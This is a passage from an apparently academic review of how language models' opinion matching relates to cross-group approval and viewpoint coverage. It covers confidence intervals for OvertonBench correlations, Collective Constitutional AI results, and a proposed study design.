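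Seven models are too few to establish this. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r from n models is to transform it, add and subtract the margin of error, and transform the results back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = −0.44

margin of error = 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3) = 0.98

The interval for z runs from −1.42 to 0.54, or correlations from −0.89 to 0.50. The data are therefore consistent with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for neutral models to cover more viewpoints. The rank correlations are weaker, at −0.32 and −0.24. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.41 from zero would take about 24 models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, cite the result as proof that covering several viewpoints isn't the same as giving safe, centrist answers. This correlation doesn't prove that, although the two ideas do differ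 by definition.

OvertonBench's own scores show how easily a negative correlation can appear. DeepSeek V3 came last on the 15 political questions and first on the 45 PRISM questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the PRISM questions. Across all eight models, the two rankings have a correlation of about −0.64. This reversal is stronger than the one between coverage and slant, even though both rankings use the same score for the same models. Chance could also explain it, since the confidence interval for eight models includes zero. Part of the difference may be real, because models can represent people well on some subjects and poorly on others.

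The cutoff of 4 may also help slanted answers. An answer that one of three groups rates 4.5 and the others rate 2 covers a third of the viewpoints, while an answer that all three rate 3.8 covers none. PARETO's averages illustrate how this could matter, although its participants rated approval instead of representation. On a scale from 1 to 5, liberals gave liberal answers an average of 4.0, which just reaches the cutoff, and the two sides gave balanced answers about 3.8 and 3.7. Under OvertonBench's rule, the liberal answer would cover one of the two sides and the balanced answer would cover neither. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models' rankings were stable under other cutoffs, so the cutoff probably doesn't explain everything.

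Neither measure is opinion matching. OvertonScore is closer to cross-group approval, since it combines several groups' ratings of one answer. Even a precise correlation between the two measures wouldn't show whether models that match polls please both sides.

### Studies that include a matching score

A few studies measure opinion matching but pair it with something other than approval. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tested models before and after tuning, alone and in combination with smaller models that the researchers had trained on the writing of particular communities. The researchers measured opinion matching with GlobalOpinionQA, telling each model which country to consider. They also measured coverage, using situations from a dataset that lists the values relevant to each one and having a language model check what share of those values each reply reflected.

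With ChatGPT and the community models, the untuned version matched countries better, with a lower Jensen-Shannon distance (0.274) than the tuned version (0.316). But the tuned version covered more of the listed values. So matching and coverage ranked the two versions in opposite orders, which fits Lake's finding that tuning puts more views into each reply. The reversal doesn't hold everywhere, since Llama 2 13B without the community models matched slightly better after tuning (0.322 against 0.329).

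Part of the higher coverage may come from longer replies, since the chat model in Lake and colleagues' study averaged 412 words per reply, compared with 37 for the base model. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, also measures both value coverage and distance from expected answer distributions on the same models, but it doesn't measure approval from opposed groups either.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) comes closer because its researchers used agreement between groups to train a model and then tested it on OpinionQA. They asked Americans what rules an AI should follow, and Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. Each proposed rule got a score:

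group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The researchers kept rules that scored at least about 0.72, the score a rule gets when 85 percent of each of the two groups agrees with it. They then trained one model on these rules and another on a set Anthropic had published for Claude, keeping the rest of the training the same.

The model with the public's rules matched American opinion slightly less well, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower on OpinionQA for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers believe it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality, and a model that follows them may reasonably decline to choose between "favor" and "oppose". But the model with the public's rules wasn't evasive in general. When asked whether the moon landing was faked,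 it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

This is the best available hint that seeking agreement between groups can lower an opinion-matching score, but it is weak. The study compared only one pair of models, and the difference was small. Participants had approved general rules, not the model's answers, and people can agree that an AI should be impartial while disagreeing about whether a particular answer is. Other raters found the two models' replies about equally helpful, but the researchers didn't report those ratings separately for liberals and conservatives.

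### What a direct test would need

A direct test would be to calculate both scores for the same models on the same issues. PARETO already provides much of the material, because its questions about participants' positions closely follow established polls. Researchers could use those questions for opinion matching as well as for sorting raters into sides. The public's distribution of opinion should come from a probability sample rather than from PARETO's participants, because quotas determined how many liberals and conservatives took part.

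Such a study needn't be larger than PARETO, which collected 29,736 evaluations of eight types of answer. The same number spread across the default responses of 24 models would give each model about 1,239 evaluations, or roughly 620 from each side. With the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed earlier, each side's average approval would have a typical error of about 0.012. That would be precise enough to separate many of the models, though not the closest ones, given that the average minimums of PARETO's five default responses ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. It wouldn't be precise enough for single issues, where each side would supply only about 31 ratings per model and the typical error would be about 0.05.

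Researchers would also need several replies from each model to every prompt. PARETO used only one, so its results can't show whether a model would argue the opposite side if asked again. With several replies, researchers could average approval over replies either before or after taking the lower side's figure, and report both results. A large difference between the two would identify models like P.

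To find out why the scores disagree, researchers could borrow an approach from psychology that Sakhawat and colleagues apply to language models. It measures each trait in more than one way and treats every result as a mixture of the trait, the effect of the measurement method and random error. Researchers could measure matching from option probabilities and from free answers sorted into positions, and measure approval with the statements "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The two matching measures should agree with each other better than either agrees with approval. If they don't, an apparent reversal may only reflect how the question was asked.

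To test the causes more directly, researchers could give one model two sets of instructions, one to write balanced answers and one to take sides in the same proportions as the public, and then ask it poll questions with and without each set. If the rankings reverse only when the poll questions come without the instructions, the scores disagree because they measure different behavior. Recalculating approval with each side weighted by its share of the public would show how much of the disagreement comes from the weights. Wu and Bodhwani similarly recommend reporting the benefit of methods that try to help the worst-served group together with any loss of fidelity to the population's distribution.

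With 24 models there are 276 pairs to compare. The most informative figure would be the share of pairs in which the two scores favor different models and both differences are clearly larger than the measurement error. That share would depend on the choice of issues. Stray and colleagues chose issues on which Americans are most divided. When the public is evenly divided on an issue, a model that splits its choices evenly matches the public however it writes. A study limited to such issues could therefore miss much of the conflict between the scores, so researchers should also include issues on which one side is much larger.
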